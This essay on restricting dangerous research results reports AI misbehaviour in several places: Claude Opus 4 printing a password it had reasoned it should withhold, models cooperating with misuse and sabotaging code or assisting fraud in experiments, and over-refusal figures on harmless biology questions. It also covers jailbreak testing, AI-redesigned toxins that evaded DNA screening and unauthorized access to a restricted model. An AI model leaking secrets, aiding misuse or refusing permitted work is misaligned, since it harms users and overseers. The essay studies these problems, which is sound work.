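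Anthropic received a mixed report on its models. They were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, but somewhat easier to *jailbreak* (trick into ignoring their safety training) than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. In one example, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to extract a password, reasoned that it should return nothing, and then printed the password.

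Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found o3 the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

OpenAI says it was already working on most of the weaknesses that Anthropic found, such as flattery of users and help with misuse. The newer material was a set of unusual scenarios, including some about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, that went beyond OpenAI's usual priorities. This fits the laboratory results, because a test written by people who have been working separately is more likely to cover something the developer's own team missed. But this is a company's own account of a joint project, and there was no comparison group. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the reports came out and credits it with large improvements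 on several of the same problems, so it is hard to tell what the exchange itself changed.

The comparisons between models also need care. In one set of tests, human testers developed a series of prompts to attack particular models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on the others. Claude may have weaknesses that attacks designed for a different model would miss.

The exchange was much less involved than a round of pairing. Each company ran its own tests and passed on the results, so neither had to teach the other how to design them. OpenAI found the work fairly straightforward and thought more standardised software would make it easier. Companies can therefore share at least some safety knowledge through a report, without working together for long.

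Later that year Anthropic built some of this skill into a free tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The tool takes a description of a behaviour, generates scenarios that might provoke it, and measures how often and how severely a model shows it. The release included results for 16 models. Users still have to decide which behaviours are worth testing and whether the results make sense.

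OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access voluntarily, and either could withdraw it for commercial reasons. Shortly after the research, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with the safety tests, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

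OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second exchange in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have covered commercial models but not unreleased ones, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. The talks got as far as drafting contracts before the deal fell through, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (late September 2026).

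Under the promise about data, the records of a test would have been deleted and could no longer leak, much like people in the epidemic model who recover and can no longer infect others. The promise would not have covered what the testers remembered.

Other kinds of cooperation continued. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Researchers can also test a competitor's released models without an exchange. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Anthropic staff, describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experiments.

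*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies were meanwhile expanding their work with outside evaluators. An evaluator can carry lessons between companies that refuse to deal with each other directly. But like a person who belongs to several bubbles, a careless evaluator could spread a hazardous result to all its clients. And if every company relies on the same few evaluators, their tests may all miss the same problems, and the companies would lose some of the variety that made the 2025 exchange useful.

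### If the groups had something to hide

Neither the puzzles nor the Harvard events involved dangerous secrets, and no one measured leakage. But the design of the puzzles suggests that a dangerous recipe would have spread during the same visits as the useful ones. In both puzzles, people learned from others by reading a remedy or a route off a screen, and one look was often enough. In the remedy game, players could click on a visitor's new ingredient to see how to make it. These experiments support keeping groups separate for a period and then bringing them into contact, but they did not test whether contact can pass on difficult knowledge while holding back easy knowledge.

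The remedy game also points to a danger that the epidemic model leaves out, which is that pairing research groups can create a hazard. In the simulation by Cencetti and colleagues, the disease exists before anybody meets, so pairing can only slow it down. In the remedy game, the most advanced remedies appeared only when people who had followed different paths met and combined what they had. Some hazards could arise in the same way. For example, one group might have software that designs toxic molecules and another might have a cheap way of making unusual molecules, neither of which would be much use to an attacker alone. If the combination of A3 and B3 had been the hazard, seven of the split groups would have created it and none of the connected groups would have.

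A remedy game lasted a little over half an hour and a route puzzle at most 14 minutes, so the games were also too short for a group to lose a skill because the only person who had it resigned. Derex and Boyd warn that small isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose knowledge in this way and would also produce new ideas more slowly. They expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best, as Cencetti and colleagues found for the speed of learning, but a half-hour game cannot show how much contact would be best for a research project that takes years.

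To test pairing more directly, researchers could teach one team in each set a difficult technique and give another team a harmless secret, such as a password worth a small payment. They could then measure how far the technique and the secret spread under constant contact, rotating pairs and no contact. The trial would need about 165 sets of teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between 48.3% and 33.3%. AI companies could not spare that many safety teams, but students could take part instead, since neither the technique nor the secret has to be dangerous.

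## How is access to dangerous results tiered today?

Scientists and journals already tier access to some dangerous results by choosing who may see them, rather than by scheduling who meets whom. An early attempt in biology failed within months, partly because no organisation was ready to hold the material and choose who received it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States independently engineered mutant versions of H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. The altered viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details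 needed to repeat the work. The board had never asked for this before. US officials planned to set up a system for giving the missing details to selected scientists and health officials.

The plan to share the details selectively was never carried out. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly work out who should hold the details and who should receive them. The NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts in March and supported publication, though its members were divided over the Dutch paper. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

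Removing a method from a manuscript is quick, but deciding who may have it and keeping it from everyone else for years takes a permanent organisation, which the NSABB did not become. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument by Snyder and colleagues that the board was supposed to give technical help with difficult dual-use experiments. But officials rarely consulted it, and it has offered no such help since the H5N1 dispute.

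### The Paraphrase Project

The next major case closely resembles the example of poisons that safety checks miss. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they found that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the toxin ricin so that the software no longer recognised them. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of the redesigned versions, and their software let them through. The team studied the proteins only on computers, so it could only predict which ones might still be toxic.

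Horvitz and Wittmann first shared the finding with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term for a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. The team then used coordinated disclosure, as they would for a software flaw.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they decided whom to bring in. They considered anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours already close enough to the problem to include. Jacob Beal, a scientist at the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies who worked on the fix, said of such people that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them."

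The rule is a sensible way to estimate how much a disclosure adds, since someone who could rediscover the flaw in an afternoon gains little from hearing about it. But it selects people for skill, not for good intentions, and skilled people with bad intentions are the most dangerous. In practice, the team also chose people by their jobs. Microsoft credits twelve contributors from eight organisations, including DNA suppliers and developers of screening software.

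Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then widened its tests to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses, to see whether the fix worked for anything besides ricin. The confidential work took ten months. In about July 2024 the team informed the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body that now has more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, and directed them to the updated software.

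Even if 100 people had known about the flaw from the first day, the assumed leak rate of 0.1% per person per year gives only an 8% chance of a leak in the ten months before the fix went out.

This case needed no pairing, although it is the kind for which pairing seemed best suited. One small group did the difficult learning together and turned most of what it learned into a software update that suppliers could install without understanding the attack. The update will eventually become outdated. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who worked on the project, said that its AI tools were already two years old when the paper appeared and that he would like someone to repeat the study every six months.

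### Who can see the withheld data

Fixing the flaw was easier than publishing it. Wittmann said the team wrote a paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Some of the experts they consulted wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others thought nobody should share such information.

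*Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025). Horvitz was not surprised, since making the work hard to reproduce was part of the aim. The researchers needed a way to let other scientists check the study without letting everyone copy it.

The researchers gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. They judged each item's sensitivity by whether releasing it would help someone do more harm than they already could with public tools. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author, told the podcast that this comparison let them publish more. The October 2025 paper in *Science* includes a good deal of information that they had left out of their December 2024 preprint.

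The material that failed this test falls into three tiers. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences. The second adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, which would save an attacker more work. The third contains the code. A developer of screening software who needs only test cases can ask for less than a scientist who wants to repeat the whole study.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said the scheme starts from the reasons for turning someone down, and that most people with a legitimate purpose should get access. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to their request, including non-disclosure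 terms, before they receive anything.

The scheme also has to outlast the people who set it up. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to store and distribute the material permanently, following the model of Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. The H5N1 plan had no such custodian, and a project funded by an ordinary research grant might run out of money while its data were still dangerous.

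IBBIS can also declassify material once the risk has subsided, which is the closest the scheme comes to recovery in the epidemic model. Something other than declassification, such as better screening, must first make the result safe. Microsoft's description gives no date or test for deciding when to declassify. A custodian has reason to be cautious, because people will blame it for releasing a file too early but may never notice the research that a late release prevented.

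Microsoft's accounts date from the launch of the scheme, when Alexanian called it a pilot. They do not give the number of people who had applied, the number IBBIS had approved or how long applicants had waited. Those figures matter more than the rules, because a committee could follow the same rules and approve nearly everyone in a week or only a handful of people in a year.

Researchers have used the route at least once more. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up study, withholds its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directs readers to IBBIS. Most of the team had also worked on the original project, so this is better evidence that the arrangement has lasted than that other scientists have adopted it. Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with others.

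### Five levels for data about viruses

The Paraphrase team negotiated its tiers for a single paper. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose general rules that would apply before anyone has written a paper. They are concerned about AI models trained on biological data. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, and the models then did noticeably worse at tasks involving those viruses. If a model gets dangerous abilities from data on dangerous viruses, controlling the data may prevent the problem earlier than controlling the model.

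The proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. They are named after the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
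| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, hardware keys and hidden marks that help trace a leaked copy |
| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing environment |
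| 4 | Which changes make viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics worse than the known natural forms | Screening of users in advance, with the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to it, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, including OpenSAFELY in England. Researchers can learn from the data without having a copy to post online, so few people hold the file even when many use it. Training a large AI model would need far more computing power than these systems usually provide, and a model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the system.

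Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would deal with the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also cover private companies, whereas much American research oversight applies only to scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer an overseer that does not also fund the research, but they say the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could begin with its own rules if Congress is slow to act.

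The levels would apply only to new data. Much existing data is public, and nobody can take back the copies. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that open data has served science well and that governments should be wary of restricting it. New data is expensive to produce and requires expertise, so a rule has to take effect in relatively few places. Even new data would be exempt during a serious outbreak of the virus concerned, because fast sharing then saves lives.

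The proposed levels leave a large gap because they would do nothing about abilities that a model can get from today's public data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, acknowledged to Axios that people can take a model whose developers left out viral data and train it further on what is already online. When Maiwald and colleagues tried this, the model regained nearly all of the lost ability. The value of the levels therefore depends on how much more dangerous the data of the next few years will be than today's.

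Bloomfield and colleagues identify another weakness in their own framework. They assign data on what a virus does to higher levels than its genetic sequence alone, because they assume a model can't easily predict what a virus does from its sequence. But some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. If this works more widely, someone could use lightly guarded level 1 data to build a model with abilities that the framework reserves for levels 3 and 4, and the levels would need revision.

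The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policy as too vague when it asks scientists whether a dangerous result can be "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They present the levels as a first attempt and expect the board to replace the phrase with lists of viral families, types of data and quantities.

The proposal has narrower support than Axios suggested when it reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), those researchers endorsed an earlier appeal, which followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The appeal called for a system to control access to data, but a dozen authors proposed the specific restrictions later.

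### RAND's disclosure forms

Classifying data by type would not have helped the Paraphrase team much, because the team's most sensitive material included code and a list of failures in particular software. Atanda and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, designed a procedure for judging individual projects, whatever form the hazard takes. They wrote it for RAND's biosecurity centre and tried it on RAND projects, but offer it to other institutions to adapt.

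Researchers first fill in a short form to go with their project proposal, saying whether the work might produce hazardous information, who could misuse it and how, and what good it might do. This usually takes less than half an hour. If the centre's managers approve the project, the researchers complete a longer form within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint, because some hazards become visible only once work is under way. They go through both forms again before publishing.

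The second form includes scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. A grid combines the average scores into a risk group, and each group has a recommended action:

- **Low risk:** proceed without restrictions.
- **Intermediate risk:** do the research, but publish it without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data.
- **High risk:** do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need to know.
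- **Critical risk:** do not do the research.

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group. The Paraphrase paper in effect combined the middle two actions. It presented the findings without the most hazardous parts, which were shared with people who could justify the request.

Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid for rare disasters. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance both get the lowest score for likelihood. If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, but both get the same rating. Since the worst biological hazards combine a small probability with enormous harm, managers would have to use their own judgement in the cases where a standard procedure would help most.

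Under RAND's approach, managers would be judging their own organisation's work. They can call in a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises them. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter because people who benefit from research may not be objective about its risks. However, an institution can adopt RAND's approach immediately, without waiting for Congress.

The forms help an institution notice a hazard early enough to change the project. They help less with sharing results on a need-to-know basis, the step at which the H5N1 plan failed. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted said that even information given to a government is very difficult to control afterward. An institution that recommended sharing results this way would still need something like IBBIS to carry it out.

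### A custodian instead of a rotation

In the IBBIS scheme and the proposed secure environments, a central custodian passes material to each approved user. This differs from a set of bubbles because the arrangement doesn't connect users to each other. With 20 approved users, the custodian has 20 links, and the 190 possible pairs of users remain unconnected unless they happen to find each other.

This arrangement contains a file much better than rotating pairs do. When each group passes a result to every new partner, ten groups can all have it after four rounds, whereas a custodian's file reaches only approved users, even over many months. There are no further rounds of sharing, so the hazard does not have to expire before the next one. Enforcement is also easier, since a custodian has to guard some files, while a scheduler would have to control whom researchers talk to. Approved users can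 still break their agreements, so the number of users matters as much as before, unless they work in a secure environment and never receive a copy.

Custodians do less to help users learn from each other. Neither Microsoft's description of the IBBIS scheme nor the proposal for data levels provides for meetings among users. Suppose two developers of screening software receive the same test cases, and one works out why a whole class of cases goes undetected. The other may spend months on the same problem without knowing that the first has solved it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described the same difficulty among scientists kept apart in covert weapons programmes. Some secure environments reduce it by keeping a public log of every analysis users run, so people can at least see what others have tried.

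A custodian could also introduce users approved for the same tier to each other at little extra risk, because they already hold the same material. They could meet as often as they liked, which would help them pass on difficult methods that take repeated contact to learn. Some risk would remain, because users may know dangerous things beyond the shared file and could combine them. A list of users would also be useful to anyone who wanted to steal the file. But the custodian could keep each group small and choose its members, which is easier than arranging a rotation for a whole research community.

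Something like this is developing in DNA screening. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of the sequences that screening should catch. Its members have responded together to several possible flaws and drawn up agreements for sharing data while a flaw is still confidential. They are now setting up a permanent working group for testers and maintainers of screening software.

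Developers of screening tools have a reason to work together: the flaws that researchers most often study in these tools tend to affect several of them at once, whereas an ordinary software flaw usually affects one program. The tools share flaws because they rely on similar biological knowledge and public data. If developers were told about such a flaw in turn, the last to hear would leave it open for months after the first had fixed it. For shared flaws, a single standing group of defenders is therefore better than pairs.

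### Objections to restricted access

Critics of restricted access can point to many existing problems, especially delay. NIH committees that decide who may use human genetic data can take months to decide on a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or directed against lines of research the committee dislikes. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Atanda and colleagues report that slow and opaque reviews have made federal guidance on dangerous biological research hard to apply, and that few projects go through the process.

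Bloomfield and colleagues accept the complaint and propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to someone neutral. Deadlines are a good remedy for neglect, but a committee with too few experts may meet them by refusing anything complicated. The Paraphrase team hopes its delay was a one-off, since the next team can copy the arrangement instead of inventing it. That is plausible for teams with similar material, but less so where experts disagree about whether to share anything at all, because a procedure for handling requests does not settle that disagreement.

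Access may also be unequal. A committee that looks for a recognisable institution will more easily approve a professor at a famous university than an independent researcher or someone at a small laboratory abroad. IBBIS lets applicants explain a missing affiliation, but they must still convince reviewers who may never have heard of them. Money is another barrier, because a secure environment with enough computing power to train AI models is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay to build one and that users' fees help run it, which would help small American laboratories more than those in poorer countries. They acknowledge that the controls will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar ones, since open data cross borders.

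Other critics worry that the checks are too weak. An affiliation and a stated purpose are evidence of competence more than of good intentions. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological work had studied virology and might have looked respectable on an application form. But imperfect vetting can reduce the risk considerably. In the earlier example of 680 recipients, there was a 49% chance that at least one would misuse the result. If vetting turns away half of the would-be misusers, the chance falls to 29%, and if it turns away nine in ten, to 6.6%. No one has measured what share a committee like the one at IBBIS turns away. Vetting also does little about honest recipients who are careless with the file or later decide to misuse it.

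The last objection is that science depends on strangers being able to check results. Proponents reply that a restricted dataset allows this much better than a redacted paper, since a sceptic can apply for the data and repeat the work. *Science* accepted that argument. But the sceptic must first satisfy the committee, and the non-disclosure terms may prevent them from publishing the examples that would prove the original authors wrong. An independent check would be more convincing if the custodian agreed in advance to let users publish their conclusions, and had someone other than the original authors decide which details to remove.

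## Can researchers use a dangerous capability without learning how it works?

Custodians such as IBBIS still give dangerous material to the people they approve. Another option is to keep the knowledge in one place and let people submit questions, as the proposed secure environments for virus data would do. A security team could use an AI model to find flaws in the team's software without having a copy of the model. The team would benefit from the dangerous capability but couldn't pass it on, so it would matter much less whom the team met.

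### A tool or a blueprint

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives this approach its name. A developer who publishes a trained AI model's file lets people inspect and copy it as well as use it. The developer can instead keep the file on a server and answer requests, so that people can use the model without inspecting or copying the file.

*Structured access* combines two kinds of control. Controls on use limit who may use the system and for what, through either the model's design or the procedure for getting an account. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those limits by altering the system or building their own version. For example, Google's image-recognition service recognises only the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, but someone with a copy of the underlying model could train it on other faces.

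Shevlane contrasts this with releasing only part of the information. Partial release works for plain facts, since a government can reveal one fact about its weapons and keep another secret. It works poorly for blueprints and code, because the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. Withholding enough to prevent misuse also prevents legitimate use. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They released the model without the code it needed to generate text. Users couldn't get any output from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

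A developer who hosts a tool can also require logins, monitor how people use it and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

Letting researchers use a tool without showing them how it works is most effective when the tool's answers are themselves harmless. A program that labels a DNA sequence as dangerous reveals little, but a model that writes a working *exploit* (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) gives its user a dangerous file. Current programmes therefore have to control the answers as well as the model.

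### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. It also announces about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, who had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' code could affect over 100 million people. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a brief based on a Reuters story, gives a total of over 100,000 flaws for April to July.

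Those counts reflect the tool's power but don't measure how much safer anyone has become. People still have to verify each flaw, report it and write a patch, which Anthropic describes as the bottleneck. Until they finish, each flaw is a new hazardous result that more people know about. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Outsiders gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the project. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and got in through a contractor's systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member of the group worked for a contractor and that the group still had access later in April, though it reportedly had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic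 said it had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems. Once a company notices this kind of access, it can end it more easily than it can recover a stolen copy.

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older vetting scheme into a larger Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work because such work is dual-use. Program members get the company's strongest models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

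| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals such as independent researchers | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
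| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids or transfers between banks | Test attacks on critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document. Red teams also need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and their organisations must run background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. All tiers forbid extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and several other activities. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

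The limits on users reduce the risk of misuse less than they seem to. If one person in a thousand wants to misuse the capability, as assumed earlier, an organisation with 75 users has a 7% chance of including at least one such person. A hundred such organisations would almost certainly include several. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the strongest cyber tools. At that scale, safety would depend more on monitoring than on vetting.

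Some customers never use the model directly. A member with separate approval can run a managed service, in which its staff use Claude on a client's systems and give the client only finished work, such as a report or a patch. Anthropic has also put a Mythos model inside a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. These customers can use a dangerous capability without learning how it works, but they also don't learn how to find the next flaw themselves.

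Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, only one of which involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected, and it ends before the three tiers opened.

### Hosted tools for biology

OpenAI runs a smaller programme for biology, Rosalind Biodefense, which it launched in May 2026. The programme offers vetted developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI is also extending access to selected US government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using the model in research on treatments for new biological threats, and a Johns Hopkins laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience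 with Rosalind Biodefense* describes monitoring and security controls only in general terms, and it covers plans more than results.

Academic groups, non-profits and small companies anywhere can apply to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI asks applicants about their biosecurity and access controls and how they will make their results available to others, and it gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. That makes sense for an early-warning system, but when a project's results are themselves dual-use, OpenAI is controlling who uses the model while encouraging those users to share what it produces.

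Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose rules that any developer could adopt. Their report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sorts AI tools trained on biological data into four levels of risk. Developers would fully release only the tools at the lowest level. Users of the other tools would have to show that they were legitimate, but developers could relax these checks for a hosted tool, because the host can monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place. More people can then use the tool, but they have less control over it.

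Carter and Butchello also explain what people can do with each part of a tool. A reviewer may be able to judge the developer's contribution from the code alone. A skilled person with enough computing power can rebuild the tool from the code and training data, and anyone with the code and weights has the finished tool. Google DeepMind already offers different levels of access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only non-commercial researchers can download the weights.

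The framework draws on interviews and a workshop, so there are no results yet on how well it works. Hosting also protects a tool only if outsiders can't easily build their own. Coding agents matched a private molecule-design program by working from its published description, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes do so when the training data are public.

### How reliably do models refuse outsiders?

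Tiers are of little use if the public version of a model answers the questions it is supposed to reserve for vetted users. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested this for SecureBio. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts):** the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse for nearly everyone.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use (149 prompts):** research topics that models should refuse for the public but could answer for verified scientists.
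- **Related Biology (144 prompts):** harmless questions, some of them close to dangerous subjects, which models should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of the 398 risky prompts, 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest, 96.4%. Among models with openly released weights, the highest refusal rate was 47.1%. Over 40% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models answered came from one theme in the most dangerous set, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. The paper does not name the theme.

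Strict models also refused more legitimate requests. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered over 98%. The refusals were concentrated on questions close to dangerous topics, which safety researchers in biology are likely to ask.

*RefusalBench* (2026), another test of how models respond to biology prompts, warns against ranking models by refusals alone. One of its alternatives is Youden's J, which here is the share of risky prompts refused plus the share of harmless prompts answered, minus one. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. On the BioTIER results, Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.73 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.74, although Opus refused slightly fewer risky prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores almost as well in its later run, because it refused 73.5% of the risky prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones. But the index gives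 equal weight to refusing a student's harmless question and answering a terrorist's risky one. For the most dangerous set of prompts, the plain refusal rate is probably the better guide.

The scores can change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals had risen by 28 percentage points, while those of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had fallen by 15 and 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer model, Beam, refused a smaller share of the most dangerous prompts (62.9%) than of the dual-use ones (67.3%), although a tiered policy should do the reverse.

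An attacker can also go to whichever model refuses least. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts at least some of the time, and adding five more models raised this only to 388. The test recorded only whether a model gave the requested information, so the answers may not have been correct or useful. Still, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. If that is right, restricting a hosted model mostly gives defenders a few months to prepare.

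BioTIER asks direct questions as a member of the public would, so it does not test whether a verified virologist gets the promised answers or whether an impostor can pass as one. An attacker might also split a forbidden question into several ordinary ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who plans to help a virus escape the immune system and could ask which parts of viral proteins antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask the same thing, so the wording is not enough to decide whether to answer.

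Wybitul proposes that models refuse such questions unless the user has a suitable credential, such as a biosafety certificate. A basic identity check would cost under two dollars per user. Even if every question about pathogens required verification, this would affect an estimated 0.85% of requests. Verification would reduce users' privacy, because the provider could link each sensitive question to a named person. Researchers in countries without the right certificates could also lose access.

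### Removing the knowledge from the model

A model that refuses a dangerous request still contains the knowledge, and a clever prompt may extract it. Filtering the training data keeps the knowledge out, but the developer then needs a separate model for every group of users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which puts each kind of dual-use knowledge in a removable part of one model.

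GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of the network, beside a large core. When the model trains on general text, the core learns as usual. When it trains on virology, the core and the virology module process the text together, but the module always learns from it while the core learns only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge then collects in the module. The output of a layer is

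h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the core and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. To withhold virology from a user, the developer sets the virology module's m to 0. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 combinations.

Roland and colleagues measure what remains of a switched-off topic by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a topic means the model predicts text on it as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a test on children's stories, a topic left switched on scored 0.99 and one switched off scored 0.61, close to the 0.65 scored with filtering. The ideal score for a removed topic is zero, but stories about different topics have a lot in common, so a model can partly predict a story without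 having learned its topic.

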